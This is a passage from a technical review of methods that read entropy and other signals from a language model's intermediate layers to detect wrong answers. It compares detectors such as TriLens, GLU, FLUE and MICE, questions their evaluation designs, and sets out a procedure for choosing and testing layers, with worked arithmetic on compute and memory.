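TriLens's developers suggest that the entropy readings help because attention and feed-forward blocks diverge when an answer is wrong. Attention may favour one token while the feed-forward block recalls another, for example. Entropy can't detect this conflict, because two blocks that each give a different token a probability of 0.9 can have the same entropies as two blocks that agree. The developers tested disagreement directly by adding the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two blocks' distributions at every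 layer. This raised AUROC by about 0.001 on average and by 0.006 at most, so there is little evidence for their explanation.

### Results and baselines

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of the three models and four datasets:

- HaluEval pairs questions with correct and invented answers.
- SQuAD2 has questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer.
- HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several passages.
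- TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions, here without a passage.

The developers sampled 10,000 examples from each dataset, half labelled right and half wrong. They trained on 80% and tested on the remaining 20%, kept related examples on the same side of the split, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

The strongest earlier detector in the comparison was ICR Probe, which computes one number per layer from the updates to the residual stream and feeds them to the same kind of neural network. *TriLens* beat it in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 12.1 AUROC points, and had the best score in 11 of them. On TriviaQA with Qwen, SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the hidden states themselves, scored 0.830 and *TriLens* scored 0.810.

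The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. Perplexity and average output entropy per token require no training on labels. The single-layer row uses the best layer for each model and dataset, so its AUROCs are slightly optimistic.

| Score | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.666 | 0.722 |
| Average output entropy | 0.707 | 0.654 | 0.697 | 0.663 |
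| ICR Probe | 0.806 | 0.770 | 0.806 | 0.772 |
| Residual-stream entropy, best single layer | 0.687 | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.786 |
| Residual-stream entropy, all layers | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.823 |
| TriLens | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.869 |

An ordinary entropy profile from the residual stream therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain over ICR Probe. Adding the entropies of the separate block outputs raised the average from 0.868 to 0.909. Attention blocks helped more than feed-forward blocks in Gemma, but less on two of the four datasets in Llama.

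The extra numbers contain new information. With a linear classifier, TriLens reached an AUROC of 0.878, whereas entering each residual-stream entropy three times gave 0.814, the same as entering it once. Combining the residual-stream entropy with the entropy of the sum of the two block outputs came close to TriLens, at 0.860. This sum equals the difference between consecutive hidden states, so anyone who has saved those states can compute it without recording the blocks separately.

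The comparison with output-only scores is less convincing because a trained classifier has an advantage over an untrained score. The developers did not train the same network on features of the output alone, such as the entropy and top probability at each answer token. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.68 for average output entropy and 0.91 for TriLens comes from the intermediate layers.

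The single-layer results suggest that the model's output contains more evidence of wrong answers than the baselines capture. In Llama, the most informative layer for HotpotQA and TriviaQA was the last one, where the entropy should equal the model's output entropy. It scored 0.864 and 0.834, compared with 0.666 and 0.593 for output entropy averaged over the whole answer. The difference probably comes from the choice of token position, since averaging can dilute a few informative tokens. On TriviaQA, the last-layer entropy alone beat ICR Probe by nine points, and adding the other 95 entropies and a neural network gained only five more.

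The results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The main table lists an average of 0.909 for TriLens, but a later table of control experiments lists 0.869 for what the paper describes as the same feature set, classifier and protocol. This four-point gap is far larger than the differences between random seeds. It is also about as large as the gain from adding the separate block outputs, although they improve on the residual stream in both sets of results. In the control experiments, the neural network does slightly worse than the linear classifier, while the main text reports that it improves results by about three points.

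### The most informative layer

The table shows which layer's residual-stream entropy best separated right answers from wrong ones, with its AUROC in brackets. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last layers are 27, 31 and 41.

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 (0.633) | 4 (0.733) | 27 (0.760) | 27 (0.720) |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 (0.727) | 11 (0.754) | 31 (0.864) | 31 (0.834) |
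| Gemma-2-9B | 1 (0.699) | 2 (0.749) | 40 (0.788) | 40 (0.803) |

No single layer was best on every dataset, even within one model. The developers attribute this to the type of question, since a model can check an answer against a passage in its early layers but must recall a fact from memory in its late ones. HotpotQA does not fit this explanation. Its questions come with passages, yet the last or second-last layer was best in every model.

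The datasets divide more neatly by where their labels came from. HaluEval and SQuAD2, where the early and middle layers did best, come with labels, whereas the developers constructed the labelled examples for HotpotQA and TriviaQA themselves. For Gemma, the AUROC is already 0.70 to 0.75 after two or three of its 42 layers. A model has done little of the processing needed to answer a question by that depth, so the score probably reflects the wording or format of the examples.

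Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied harmful prompts rather than wrong answers. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, they found that trends in middle-layer entropy across a prompt's tokens can help to flag harmful prompts, and that this signal weakens at the final layer.

### Answers that the model did not write

The *TriLens* experiments recorded entropies during a teacher-forced pass, in which the model processes a question and a finished answer together. The answer need not be one that the model would have given. This differs from the paper's introduction, which presents the method as a way to see uncertainty before a model produces a wrong answer.

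In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the invented answers, and the dataset supplies the correct ones. In SQuAD2, the original labels show whether the passage answers the question, so a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise unanswerable questions rather than a model's own mistakes.

For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the developers mention only a "fixed benchmark-specific preprocessing pipeline" and do not explain where the answers came from. Some details suggest that the answers were supplied here too. Every dataset has equal numbers of right and wrong examples, and the splits keep groups of examples together, as they would if each question appeared with both a right and a wrong answer. The developers' account of errors also refers to a "forced context" that fixes the output on the wrong token. None of this is conclusive, and the limit of 32 tokens per response would suit generated answers equally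 well. So at least half of the 12 results do not concern text that the model itself would produce, and the source of the text in the rest is unknown.

The distinction matters because a transformer language model computes each hidden state only from the current and earlier tokens. Suppose a dataset pairs the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" and with "Sydney". The hidden states before the answer are identical in both cases, and so are their entropies. A classifier can therefore separate the pair only from states computed after the model has processed at least part of the answer, which means it measures how the model responds to an answer it is given. When that answer is "Sydney", the response may differ between a model that would have generated "Canberra" and one that would have generated "Sydney" itself. In practice, a detector has to catch the second model's error.

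Perplexity separates right from wrong answers in HaluEval with an AUROC of only 0.56, so the models do not simply assign lower probability to the invented answers. A difference in style could also produce this result. If the invented answers are longer and more fluent, their later tokens are easy to predict, which lowers their perplexity even when the first few tokens are surprising. A classifier that uses 96 entropies could detect such a difference without learning anything about truth. Training a classifier on only the length and wording of the answers would show how much of the entropy classifier's AUROC this difference explains.

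By contrast, Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, tested answers that the models had generated themselves. Their score, GLU, needs no labels. It averages the output uncertainty over the most uncertain tokens and increases the result when the answer's hidden states spread over many directions. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, GLU had an AUROC of 0.834, and the error rate was about 84 percentage points higher in the most uncertain tenth of answers than in the least uncertain tenth. TriLens, which uses labels, had an AUROC of 0.810 for the same model and dataset, but on different examples.

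GLU's average over 18 combinations of model and dataset was much lower, at 0.676. On long-form answers from Gemma 3 it was 0.358, well below chance. The answer's average log-probability, which uses only the output, averaged 0.655. On answers that models actually gave, using the hidden states therefore improved on a very simple score by about two points. Medina and colleagues report that GLU won 13 of the 18 comparisons, but these were against two other baselines, both weaker on average than the log-probability.

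These experiments differ in too many ways to show how much TriLens gains from supplied answers. A direct test would grade each model's own answers to the questions and score them with the published TriLens classifiers. The drop in AUROC would measure the effect.

### Transfer and the comparison with DoLa

If the classifier relied on quirks of one dataset, it should fail on another. To test this, TriLens was trained on each dataset in turn and tested on the other three. Its average AUROC fell only from 0.907 to 0.848, while ICR Probe averaged 0.738 on unfamiliar datasets and SAPLMA 0.678. Training on SQuAD2 transferred best (0.863 on average) and training on TriviaQA worst (0.826). A single classifier per model, trained on all four datasets together, averaged 0.895.

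This transfer between datasets is the best evidence that TriLens measures something general. It rules out the crudest explanations, such as a phrase that occurs only in one dataset's wrong answers, but not quirks that the datasets share. All four consist of short factual questions, and HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA. If the pipeline placed right and wrong answers side by side in every dataset, any difference in their length could also transfer. Transfer to answers that the models wrote themselves would be more informative.

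The developers also compared entropy with the quantity DoLa uses to select a layer, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's distribution and the output distribution. They trained the same kind of network on one divergence per layer. They appear to have done this only for Llama, since the TriLens scores in the comparison match that model's.

| Features | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
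|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the output | 0.762 | 0.854 | 0.893 | 0.868 |
| Residual-stream entropy | 0.871 | 0.898 | 0.912 | 0.854 |
| TriLens | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.886 |
| TriLens and divergence together | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.942 | 0.886 |

TriLens leads the divergence by seven points on average, but it uses three numbers per layer instead of one. Residual-stream entropy, the fairer comparison, leads the divergence by four points. On TriviaQA, the divergence does better. Adding the divergence to TriLens changes almost nothing, so the two kinds of feature seem to contain much the same evidence about errors.

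According to the developers, the divergence does badly on HaluEval because the intermediate layers have already converged on the final prediction. This would be unusual for Llama, since Chlenski and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B the logit lens came close to the output only in the last few layers. Convergence might happen earlier if the token after the answer is very easy to predict, but this is hard to check because the developers specify only "a fixed readout rule" for the position.

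### Rank trajectories, mixed layers and hidden-state similarity

Other detectors use the intermediate layers without computing an entropy at each one. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project report from the University at Buffalo, tracks the rank of the correct next token through the layers of Qwen3-0.6B. Its score combines how steadily the rank improves, how early the token enters the top 100, and the share of layers at which it is in the top 10. On 32,453 tokens of ordinary text, the score predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for softmax probability.

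This score cannot work as a detector because it requires knowing the correct token. By the strict definition that Rathi used to fit the score, the model is right exactly when the correct token ranks first at the last layer, so the last-layer rank alone would have an AUROC of 1. The weights were also fitted on the same corpus used for testing. Even with these advantages, the score had an AUROC of 0.601 on tokens with a softmax probability between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.837 for softmax. A score that followed the model's own top token through the layers would be usable in practice, but its AUROC could be quite different.

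In *FLUE*, Gao, Gong and colleagues try to imitate repeated runs of a model within a single pass. They select a range of layers with similar hidden states, mix these states with random weights, and send each mixture through the LM head. The variation between mixtures gives an uncertainty for each token, and a small trained network combines these into a score for the answer. The method's AUROC averaged 0.792 over eight models and five datasets. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning, averaged 0.802 but took five times as long in a test on Llama 2 7B.

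FLUE did badly on Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model in the study, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.74, compared with 0.75 to 0.89 for semantic entropy. The theoretical argument for the method is also weak. Gao and colleagues prove that it approximates dropout, an established way to make a network's output vary, in the limit where the layers come to point in the same direction and the random weights become equal. But in that limit every mixture is the same, so there is no variation to measure.

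Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, do not use the LM head to compute their score. They measure the cosine similarity s(ℓ) between each layer's hidden state and the last one, and find the layer τ where this curve bends most sharply. One half of the score is high if the similarity varies little up to τ. The other half is the average slope after τ. Since the last layer's similarity to itself is 1, the slope simplifies to

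(1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ)

A token therefore counts as more certain if its hidden state at τ is still far from the final one and few layers remain. Early-exit methods treat the opposite pattern as a sign of confidence in the prediction itself.

Over 24 combinations of model and question-answering dataset, with answers written by the models themselves, the average AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.663 for length-normalised entropy. But the ablation results are puzzling. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, the two halves of the score had AUROCs of 0.511 and 0.474 separately and 0.767 together. Two scores at chance level can add up to such a strong one only if their errors almost cancel, and Bu and colleagues do not show that they do. The 0.708 average is doubtful without an independent replication.

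The table compares the methods by their average AUROC and by an output-only score from the same study.

| Method | Source of the answers | Training | AUROC | Output-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | Supplied in at least two of four datasets | Classifier | 0.909 | 0.681 (average entropy) |
| LayerLens | Ordinary text, correct token known | Three weights | 0.815 | 0.778 (softmax) |
| FLUE | The models | Small network | 0.792 | 0.688 (length-normalised entropy) |
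| Hidden-state similarity | The models | None | 0.708 | 0.663 (length-normalised entropy) |
| GLU | The models | None | 0.676 | 0.655 (log-probability) |

AUROCs are not comparable across rows because the tasks and the proportion of easy cases differ. The gap within each row is more informative. It is largest for TriLens, the only method here that both uses a classifier trained on many features and is tested on supplied answers. Among the methods tested on the models' own answers, the gap is 10 points for FLUE, which includes a trained network, and 2 to 5 points for the untrained scores.

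### Confidence in tool calls

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, made the fairest comparison with output confidence. They studied tool calls, the commands that a language model writes to operate other software. A wrong command can delete files, so a program needs to know when to hold one back. Their method, MICE, works on the model's own output:

1. Let the model write the tool call, always choosing the most probable token.
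2. At each earlier layer, take the top token at every position of this call, which gives one string per layer.
3. Measure how similar each string is to the final call with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning.
4. Feed these similarities and the call's output probability to a classifier trained on 1,500 labelled examples.

They tested three Llama 3 models on 750 tool calls across 50 programming interfaces. They also recalibrated the output probability alone on the same labelled examples, so both methods were trained.

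Recalibration alone fixed the calibration. In Llama 3 8B, a smoothed version of ECE was 0.184 for the raw probability, 0.039 after recalibration and 0.040 for the better version of MICE. The intermediate layers helped distinguish correct calls from wrong ones. Subramani and colleagues gave 1 point for executing a correct call, 0 for not executing a call and a penalty for executing a wrong one, then averaged the score over penalties from mild to severe.

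| Model | Recalibrated output probability | MICE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.057 | 0.095 |

These gains over a trained baseline are statistically significant, and they were measured on text that the models wrote. But the output probability was the most important feature in both versions of MICE, and about three times as important as any other in the better one. In the simpler version, a logistic regression, the output probability alone performed about as well as the full set of features.

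When tested on an interface missing from its training data, MICE did no better than the recalibrated output probability. With fewer than about 150 training examples, recalibration worked better. Subramani and colleagues also found that comparing the layers' full probability distributions worked significantly worse than comparing the strings. They did not test entropy, so it is still unknown whether an entropy profile would add anything to a recalibrated output probability on a model's own answers.

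## Choosing layers and testing them against the output

The final hidden state gives the exact entropy of a model's output, which earlier layers can at best approximate. Earlier layers can help with other tasks, such as studying how a prediction develops, stopping the computation early, or predicting errors that the output's entropy misses. Each task requires a different test, and the best layer varies so much between models and datasets that researchers have to find it using held-out text.

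### The layers used so far

Few of the experiments in the earlier sections relied on a single fixed layer.

| Work | Layers read | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues, tuned lens | Every layer | One trained map for each |
| Ali and colleagues, Entropy-Lens | Every layer | No selection |
| Brothers and colleagues, residual cross-entropy | Every layer | No selection |
| Joshi and colleagues, calibration | Every layer | No selection; late drop in ECE at layers 28–31 |
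| Stolfo and colleagues, entropy neurons | Neurons in the last layer | Only the final normalisation and LM head follow |
| Schuster and colleagues, CALM | One decoder layer per token | First layer whose confidence reaches a threshold |
| Chuang and colleagues, DoLa | One early layer per token | Largest divergence within a range chosen on validation data |
| *TriLens* | Every layer, three readings in each | A classifier weights them |
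| Subramani and colleagues, MICE | Every earlier layer | A classifier weights them |
| Storaï and Hwang, HARP | Output only | Entropy above 1 bit |

The row on entropy neurons needs a qualification, because these neurons may not always have long output vectors. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with long vectors, but *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) selects last-layer neurons of any vector length that have a low LogitVar and write mainly in directions that the LM head maps close to zero. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons have shorter output vectors than the others, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2. Du and colleagues began with the quarter of neurons that had the longest vectors, so their lists for Llama models may have missed neurons with short ones. However, a neuron with a short vector needs a large activation to change the normalisation's divisor, so these weights alone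 do not show that the neurons regulate confidence.

### Tests of an intermediate distribution

Matching entropies are weak evidence that an earlier layer agrees with the output. The distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) both have an entropy of 0.80 nats, but their most probable tokens differ and the KL divergence between them is 1.17 nats. A layer could match the output's entropy at every position and still give most of the probability to the wrong token each time.

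The tests below detect different faults, so a researcher usually needs several of them.

| Test | Fault that it detects | Fault that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL from the output | Any difference in the probabilities | Rare large errors hidden in the average |
| Top-1 agreement | Wrong leading token | Wrong confidence in the right token |
| Average bias | Systematic preference for some tokens | Errors that cancel across positions |
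| Rank correlation of entropies | Wrong order of positions by uncertainty | Wrong tokens or a wrong scale |
| Regression slope and intercept | Wrong scale or offset in the entropy | Wrong tokens |
| Added predictive value | Duplication of what the output already provides | Whether the model uses the information |

The KL divergence is easier to judge beside a baseline. A lens that ignores the context and always gives the average output distribution p̄ has an average divergence of KL(p‖p̄). The share of this divergence that a layer removes is

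R(ℓ) = 1 − average KL(p‖q(ℓ)) / average KL(p‖p̄)

R is 1 for a layer that matches the output perfectly, 0 for one that does as well as the average distribution, and negative for one that does worse. In the earlier example with two contexts, the output gives token A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the baseline divergence is 0.37 nats. A layer that gives 0.7 and 0.3 has a KL of 0.12 and an R of 0.68. The lens that always favours A has a KL of 0.88 and an R of −1.4, even though its entropies match the output's.

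Top-1 agreement can be too strict when several tokens are almost equally likely. A less strict measure is the rank of the model's chosen token at each layer, which *LLM Microscope* uses together with entropy and cross-entropy. One reason the paper gives for preferring rank to probability is that the same low probability may belong to the most likely next word after "The" but to a token far down the list after "Harriet Tub".

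Belrose and colleagues measured average bias, which is high if a layer favours the same wrong tokens throughout a text, for example by repeating the input token.

For the regression, the researcher fits

H(output) ≈ a + b · H(ℓ)

over many positions. If a layer reports half the output's entropy at every position, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 but the slope b is 2. Anyone who only wants to rank positions can ignore this error, while anyone who applies a fixed threshold in nats cannot. Noise in the intermediate entropy pulls the slope towards zero, so a low slope does not necessarily mean that the layer exaggerates differences in uncertainty.

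A calibrated lens's average entropy exceeds the output's by the average KL between them. A layer with the same average entropy as the output but an average KL of 0.5 nats is therefore miscalibrated. Its overconfidence at some positions lowers its average entropy, offsetting the increase caused by the information it lacks.

### Predictive value beyond the output

An intermediate entropy that predicts errors may be only a noisy copy of the output entropy, in which case it adds nothing useful. To test this, one can train a classifier on features of the output alone, such as its entropy and top probability, and an otherwise identical classifier that also receives the intermediate entropy. The difference between their scores on new prompts is the predictive value that the intermediate entropy adds. Subramani and colleagues made a similar comparison for tool calls, with the output probability recalibrated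 on the same labels.

This comparison is still needed when a measure correlates consistently with errors. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* found that 97% of the correlations between wrong answers and the top token settling at a later layer were positive, although most were weak. Chance is unlikely to explain such consistency, but the settling layer may not help predict errors once the output's confidence is known, because the model may settle late on the same questions where its final probabilities are low.

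### A selection procedure

The following procedure keeps the choice of layer separate from its evaluation.

1. Write down the purpose, the kind of text, and the test that will decide the choice.
2. Divide the prompts into a selection set and a test set, plus a training set if the method needs a tuned lens or a classifier.
3. Run the model and confirm that the final hidden state reproduces the output.
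4. On the selection set, compute the tests at every layer.
5. Choose a layer by the rule from step 1. For early stopping, this could be the earliest layer with a KL below a fixed tolerance. For error prediction, it could be the layer with the most added predictive value.
6. Run the chosen layer once on the test set and report the result with a confidence interval.

To study the model's computation, it is usually better to skip step 5 and report the entropy, KL and bias of every layer. Readers can then see which parts of the entropy profile come from poor readings. Good agreement with the output does not show that the model uses the decoded information. Showing this requires an intervention, such as those of Belrose and colleagues.

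Choosing and evaluating a layer on the same data inflates its score. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.60 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best layer will appear to score about 0.64. In practice, errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller, but not zero. *TriLens* avoids the problem in its main results by giving the classifier every layer, and lists the best single layers only as a description.

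Related examples must also stay in the same set. *What do your logits know?*, a study of models that answer questions about images, keeps each image, its distorted copies and all questions about them in the same set. A random split would have let a classifier recognise images from its training data. For text, the same applies to paraphrases of a question, several answers to one prompt, and passages from one document.

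### Resampling by prompt

Confidence intervals should treat the prompt as the unit, because the tokens within a prompt are not independent. If 100 prompts have 200 tokens each, and the errors of two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the average error is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11, times what it would be for independent tokens. The average over these 20,000 tokens is only as precise as an average over about 1,800 independent ones, and intervals computed without the correlation are less than a third of the proper width.

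The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. It draws as many prompts as the dataset contains, with replacement, keeps all the tokens of each drawn prompt, and recomputes the statistic. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed values is the interval. Chlenski and colleagues use 1,000 repetitions for their measures of agreement between models, which are computed on 27,516 text segments from 3,270 prompts. To compare two layers, one should compute the difference between them on the same resampled prompts each time and take the interval of that difference, because a hard prompt affects both layers.

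### Mixed text can make agreement look better

A high correlation over all positions may only reflect differences between groups of positions. On yes/no questions, Chlenski and colleagues compared how strongly Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o favoured "yes" over "no". The squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer. Much of the overall correlation therefore came from both models tending to favour the correct answer, and their confidence was less closely correlated within each group.

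Entropy has a similar problem because it depends heavily on who wrote the text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the output entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at every token of its own chat answers and of ordinary web text. The median was 0.02 nats on its own answers and 1.74 nats on web text. If a test mixed the two kinds of text, the entropy of an early layer that only distinguished chat from web pages would correlate strongly with the output entropy, even if the layer contained no information about which tokens within an answer were uncertain.

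Chat formatting explains only part of this difference. G. and Lindsey gave five instruction-tuned models their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A layer or threshold chosen on web text or on another model's answers may therefore be wrong for a model's own output.

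The median of 0.02 nats also means that about half of the tokens in an answer are nearly certain. A layer can have high top-1 agreement over the whole answer just by matching the output on these easy tokens. Reporting the test results separately for positions where the output entropy is above, say, 0.5 nats shows how the layer performs on uncertain tokens.

### Comparing models of different depth

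Layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model and a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one, so comparisons between models usually use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total. These comparisons require consistent layer numbering, because some papers count from 0 and some libraries put the embeddings first in the list of hidden states.

Relative depth allows layers to be compared across models, but the best layer in one model may not be best at the same relative depth in another. On the SQuAD2 dataset, the best single layers in *TriLens* were at relative depths of 0.18 in Qwen, 0.38 in Llama and 0.07 in Gemma. For some effects, distance from the output may be a better scale. For example, Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in the last layer of both GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and LLaMA2 7B, which has 32. Plotting the results on both scales shows which one gives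 the closer match between models. Either scale can suggest where to look in a new model, but the tests must be repeated on that model.

### When to train a tuned lens

A tuned lens is worth training to estimate the output from an earlier layer if the logit lens has a high KL or a clear bias. A simpler correction is to fit one temperature per layer, which multiplies all the logits by the same number. If that removes most of the KL, the layer ranked the tokens correctly but its logits had the wrong scale. If the top tokens are wrong, no temperature can correct them, but the tuned lens's trained matrix and offset might.

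Training the lens may be unnecessary for predicting errors. A classifier can learn that a layer's entropy is always too high or too low, and a lens reading can estimate the output poorly and still differ between right and wrong answers. Settling this requires comparing how much the trained and untrained lenses each improve error prediction on the same prompts.

The tuned lens can show a result too early and the logit lens too late, so neither alone can identify the layer where a step in the computation happens. If an answer appears at different layers under the two lenses, it is safer to report a range of layers than a single one.

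The training text should resemble the text the lens will be used on. Most published maps were trained on general text, but many applications concern a chat model's own answers. A lens that passes the tests on web text should also have to pass them on those answers, and R(ℓ) shows whether it still does better than a fixed guess.

### Arithmetic and memory

Reading every layer costs more than running the model. For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, one readout takes 4,096 × 128,256, or about 525 million, multiplications and as many additions. With 32 layers, that is

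2 × 32 × 4,096 × 128,256 ≈ 34 billion operations per token

A forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion, so reading out every layer roughly triples the total. One readout takes about as much arithmetic as 2.4 of the model's layers. Early-exit software that checks the full vocabulary after every layer would therefore do more arithmetic than it could save. Reading every fourth layer reduces the extra arithmetic to about half a forward pass. A tuned lens adds only 3% to each readout, because its matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, while the language-model head's is 128,256 by 4,096.

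Memory is the more common obstacle. Each 32-bit logit takes four bytes, so storing all of them for 1,000 tokens takes

1,000 × 32 × 128,256 × 4 bytes ≈ 16 GB

The hidden states for the same tokens take only 0.26 GB in a 16-bit format, so it is better to save them and recompute the logits when needed.

Processing the positions in chunks keeps memory use low. The program takes, for example, 64 positions at one layer, computes their logits, reduces them to a few numbers and deletes the logits before going on. The logits for 64 positions take 33 MB, and the KL divergence also requires the output's logits for the same positions, which take another 33 MB. To measure the average bias, the program adds each distribution to a running total for its layer, and the totals for all 32 layers take 16 MB.

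If even one position is too large, the program can divide the vocabulary instead. It keeps the largest logit so far, m, and two running sums:

s = Σ exp(z(v) − m)

t = Σ z(v) · exp(z(v) − m)

If a new chunk has a larger maximum m′, the program multiplies both sums by exp(m − m′) and then adds the new terms. At the end,

H = m + log s − t/s

which is log Z minus the expected logit, as before. In the four-token example, suppose the logits 1 and 0 arrive first and 3 and 2 second. After the first chunk, m is 1, s is 1.37 and t is 1. The second chunk raises m to 3, so both sums shrink by a factor of exp(−2), to 0.185 and 0.135. Adding the new terms gives s = 1.553 and t = 3.871, and H is 3 + 0.440 − 2.493 = 0.95 nats, the same as from the whole vocabulary at once.

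Chunking reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic. The simplest way to reduce the arithmetic is to read fewer positions, such as the last token of the question and the tokens of a short answer. Another way is to choose the layers on a small selection set and read only those layers afterwards.

### Reasoning steps that produce no token

All of these tests need an output distribution, but some models have intermediate steps that don't produce one. *Lapras* describes a training method for language models that answer questions about sensor recordings, such as electrocardiograms. Before answering, the model takes six steps called continuous thoughts. At each step, it passes its last hidden state through a small trained network and uses the result as the next input. It doesn't choose a token during these steps, so it doesn't use the LM head until the answer begins.

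Its developers still applied the LM head to these hidden states for one example. The average entropy was 4.5 bits (3.1 nats), equivalent to about 22 effective tokens. Reasoning in words on the same example took 140 steps, nearly all with low entropy. The developers conclude that each thought keeps several candidates open, but they also call the distribution a "diagnostic readout", which is fair because the model does not use it.

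High entropy here could also mean that the LM head cannot decode the vector. The model is trained to predict the answer and, at the first answer token, to match the hidden states of a model that reasons in words. Neither objective requires a thought to be readable as a token. The thoughts reach the model through the small network instead, and average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 62.2% when the developers removed that network. Decoding the thoughts with the LM head did produce readable text related to the question, so the top tokens are probably meaningful. But this is weak evidence about the probabilities of the other tokens, which determine the entropy.

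The figure of 22 tokens also comes from an average over six thoughts, and the entropy fell after the first. Six thoughts with similar entropy would average 4.5 bits, but so would one at 9 bits followed by five at about 3.6, which is 12 effective tokens. Reporting the entropy of each thought separately would be more informative. High entropy is also not typical of all such models, since the Coconut version of GPT-2 had low entropy at these positions at every layer.

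Ending the reasoning early and letting the model answer gives a better-founded measurement. The distribution over its answer is then a real output, and researchers can compare its confidence with its accuracy. *Lapras* includes most of what this requires. On questions about how a change in a recording would affect an outcome, a model trained with six thoughts was right 54.9% of the time after one thought and 67.3% after six. In recognising physical activities, it did as well after one thought as after six. *Lapras* also plots the answer's probability after each step for one example per task. A second answer stayed plausible until late in the continuous reasoning, whereas reasoning in words usually settled on an answer at the first step. Stopping early measures uncertainty about the answer, not the content of a thought, and it puts the model in a situation it did not encounter in training.

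*Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which a model computes several streams of hidden states and predicts the next token from the last one. In a version of Qwen3-8B with eight streams, the earlier streams often had a different top token from the final stream, and their entropy was higher. The paper interprets this as a sign that the earlier streams keep a broader set of candidates. The final stream provides an output for testing that interpretation. An R well above zero for the earlier streams would strengthen it, but if R were near zero, their high entropy would reflect unreadable hidden states.

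### What the readout leaves out

Hidden states contain far more information than an entropy value can express. *What do your logits know?* measures where that information is lost. Three vision-language models answered, in one word, whether an image contained a certain object. The researchers trained linear classifiers to recover details of the image from the hidden states or from the final logits of the first answer token. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on synthetic images. The logits are those of the tokens that scored highest anywhere in the training data.

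| Source | Accuracy for the object's colour | Average error in the number of background objects |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2 logits ("yes" and "no") | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| As many logits as layers (30–40) | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The colour was almost unrecoverable from two logits but fully recoverable from a few dozen, even though the task required only a yes-or-no answer. The LM head therefore preserves most of the information. It maps 4,096 numbers to more than 100,000, and the complete set of logits determines the normalised hidden state, apart from the few directions that don't affect the logits. The final normalisation discards the vector's length, but most of the loss occurs when the whole distribution is reduced to a single entropy value.

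For error detection, this suggests adding more features of the output before turning to earlier layers. A classifier that receives the 50 highest logits might detect errors that an entropy value doesn't reveal, with almost no extra computation. The image experiment did not test this, because its classifiers predicted properties of the image rather than the model's mistakes.

Hidden states can also predict uncertainty that the logits express poorly. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares models with the entropy of people's answers, which measures how much a group disagrees. For one Gemma model, a probe on the hidden states reached a correlation of about 0.6 with human entropy, while measures based on the logits reached 0.32. The paper calls this an extreme example, and the 0.6 is the maximum over all layers, so the selection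 effect described above may have inflated it. Human entropy is also a different target from the model's own uncertainty, since people can disagree about a question on which the model is certain.

### Looking for entropy directly

G. and Lindsey looked for the entropy of a model's next-token distribution in its hidden states, without projecting them through the LM head. They took the hidden states at layer 21 of an 80-layer model, sorted them into bins by that entropy, and averaged each bin. The averages formed an ordered curve, so the hidden state about a quarter of the way through the model already varies systematically with the entropy of the final output.

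Averaging thousands of hidden states removes the scatter within each bin, so even a weak relationship can produce a smooth curve. The curve therefore does not show how well one could estimate the entropy at a single token. The cross-validated error of a probe on individual tokens would measure that.

Such a linear probe, if trained on one kind of text, might also barely detect entropy in another. The curve for a base model reading web text and the curve for the instruction-tuned model reading its own answers lay in nearly perpendicular directions. To find out why, G. and Lindsey kept the tuned model and chat format but replaced the model's answers with those of a small Qwen model. The directions were still almost perpendicular.

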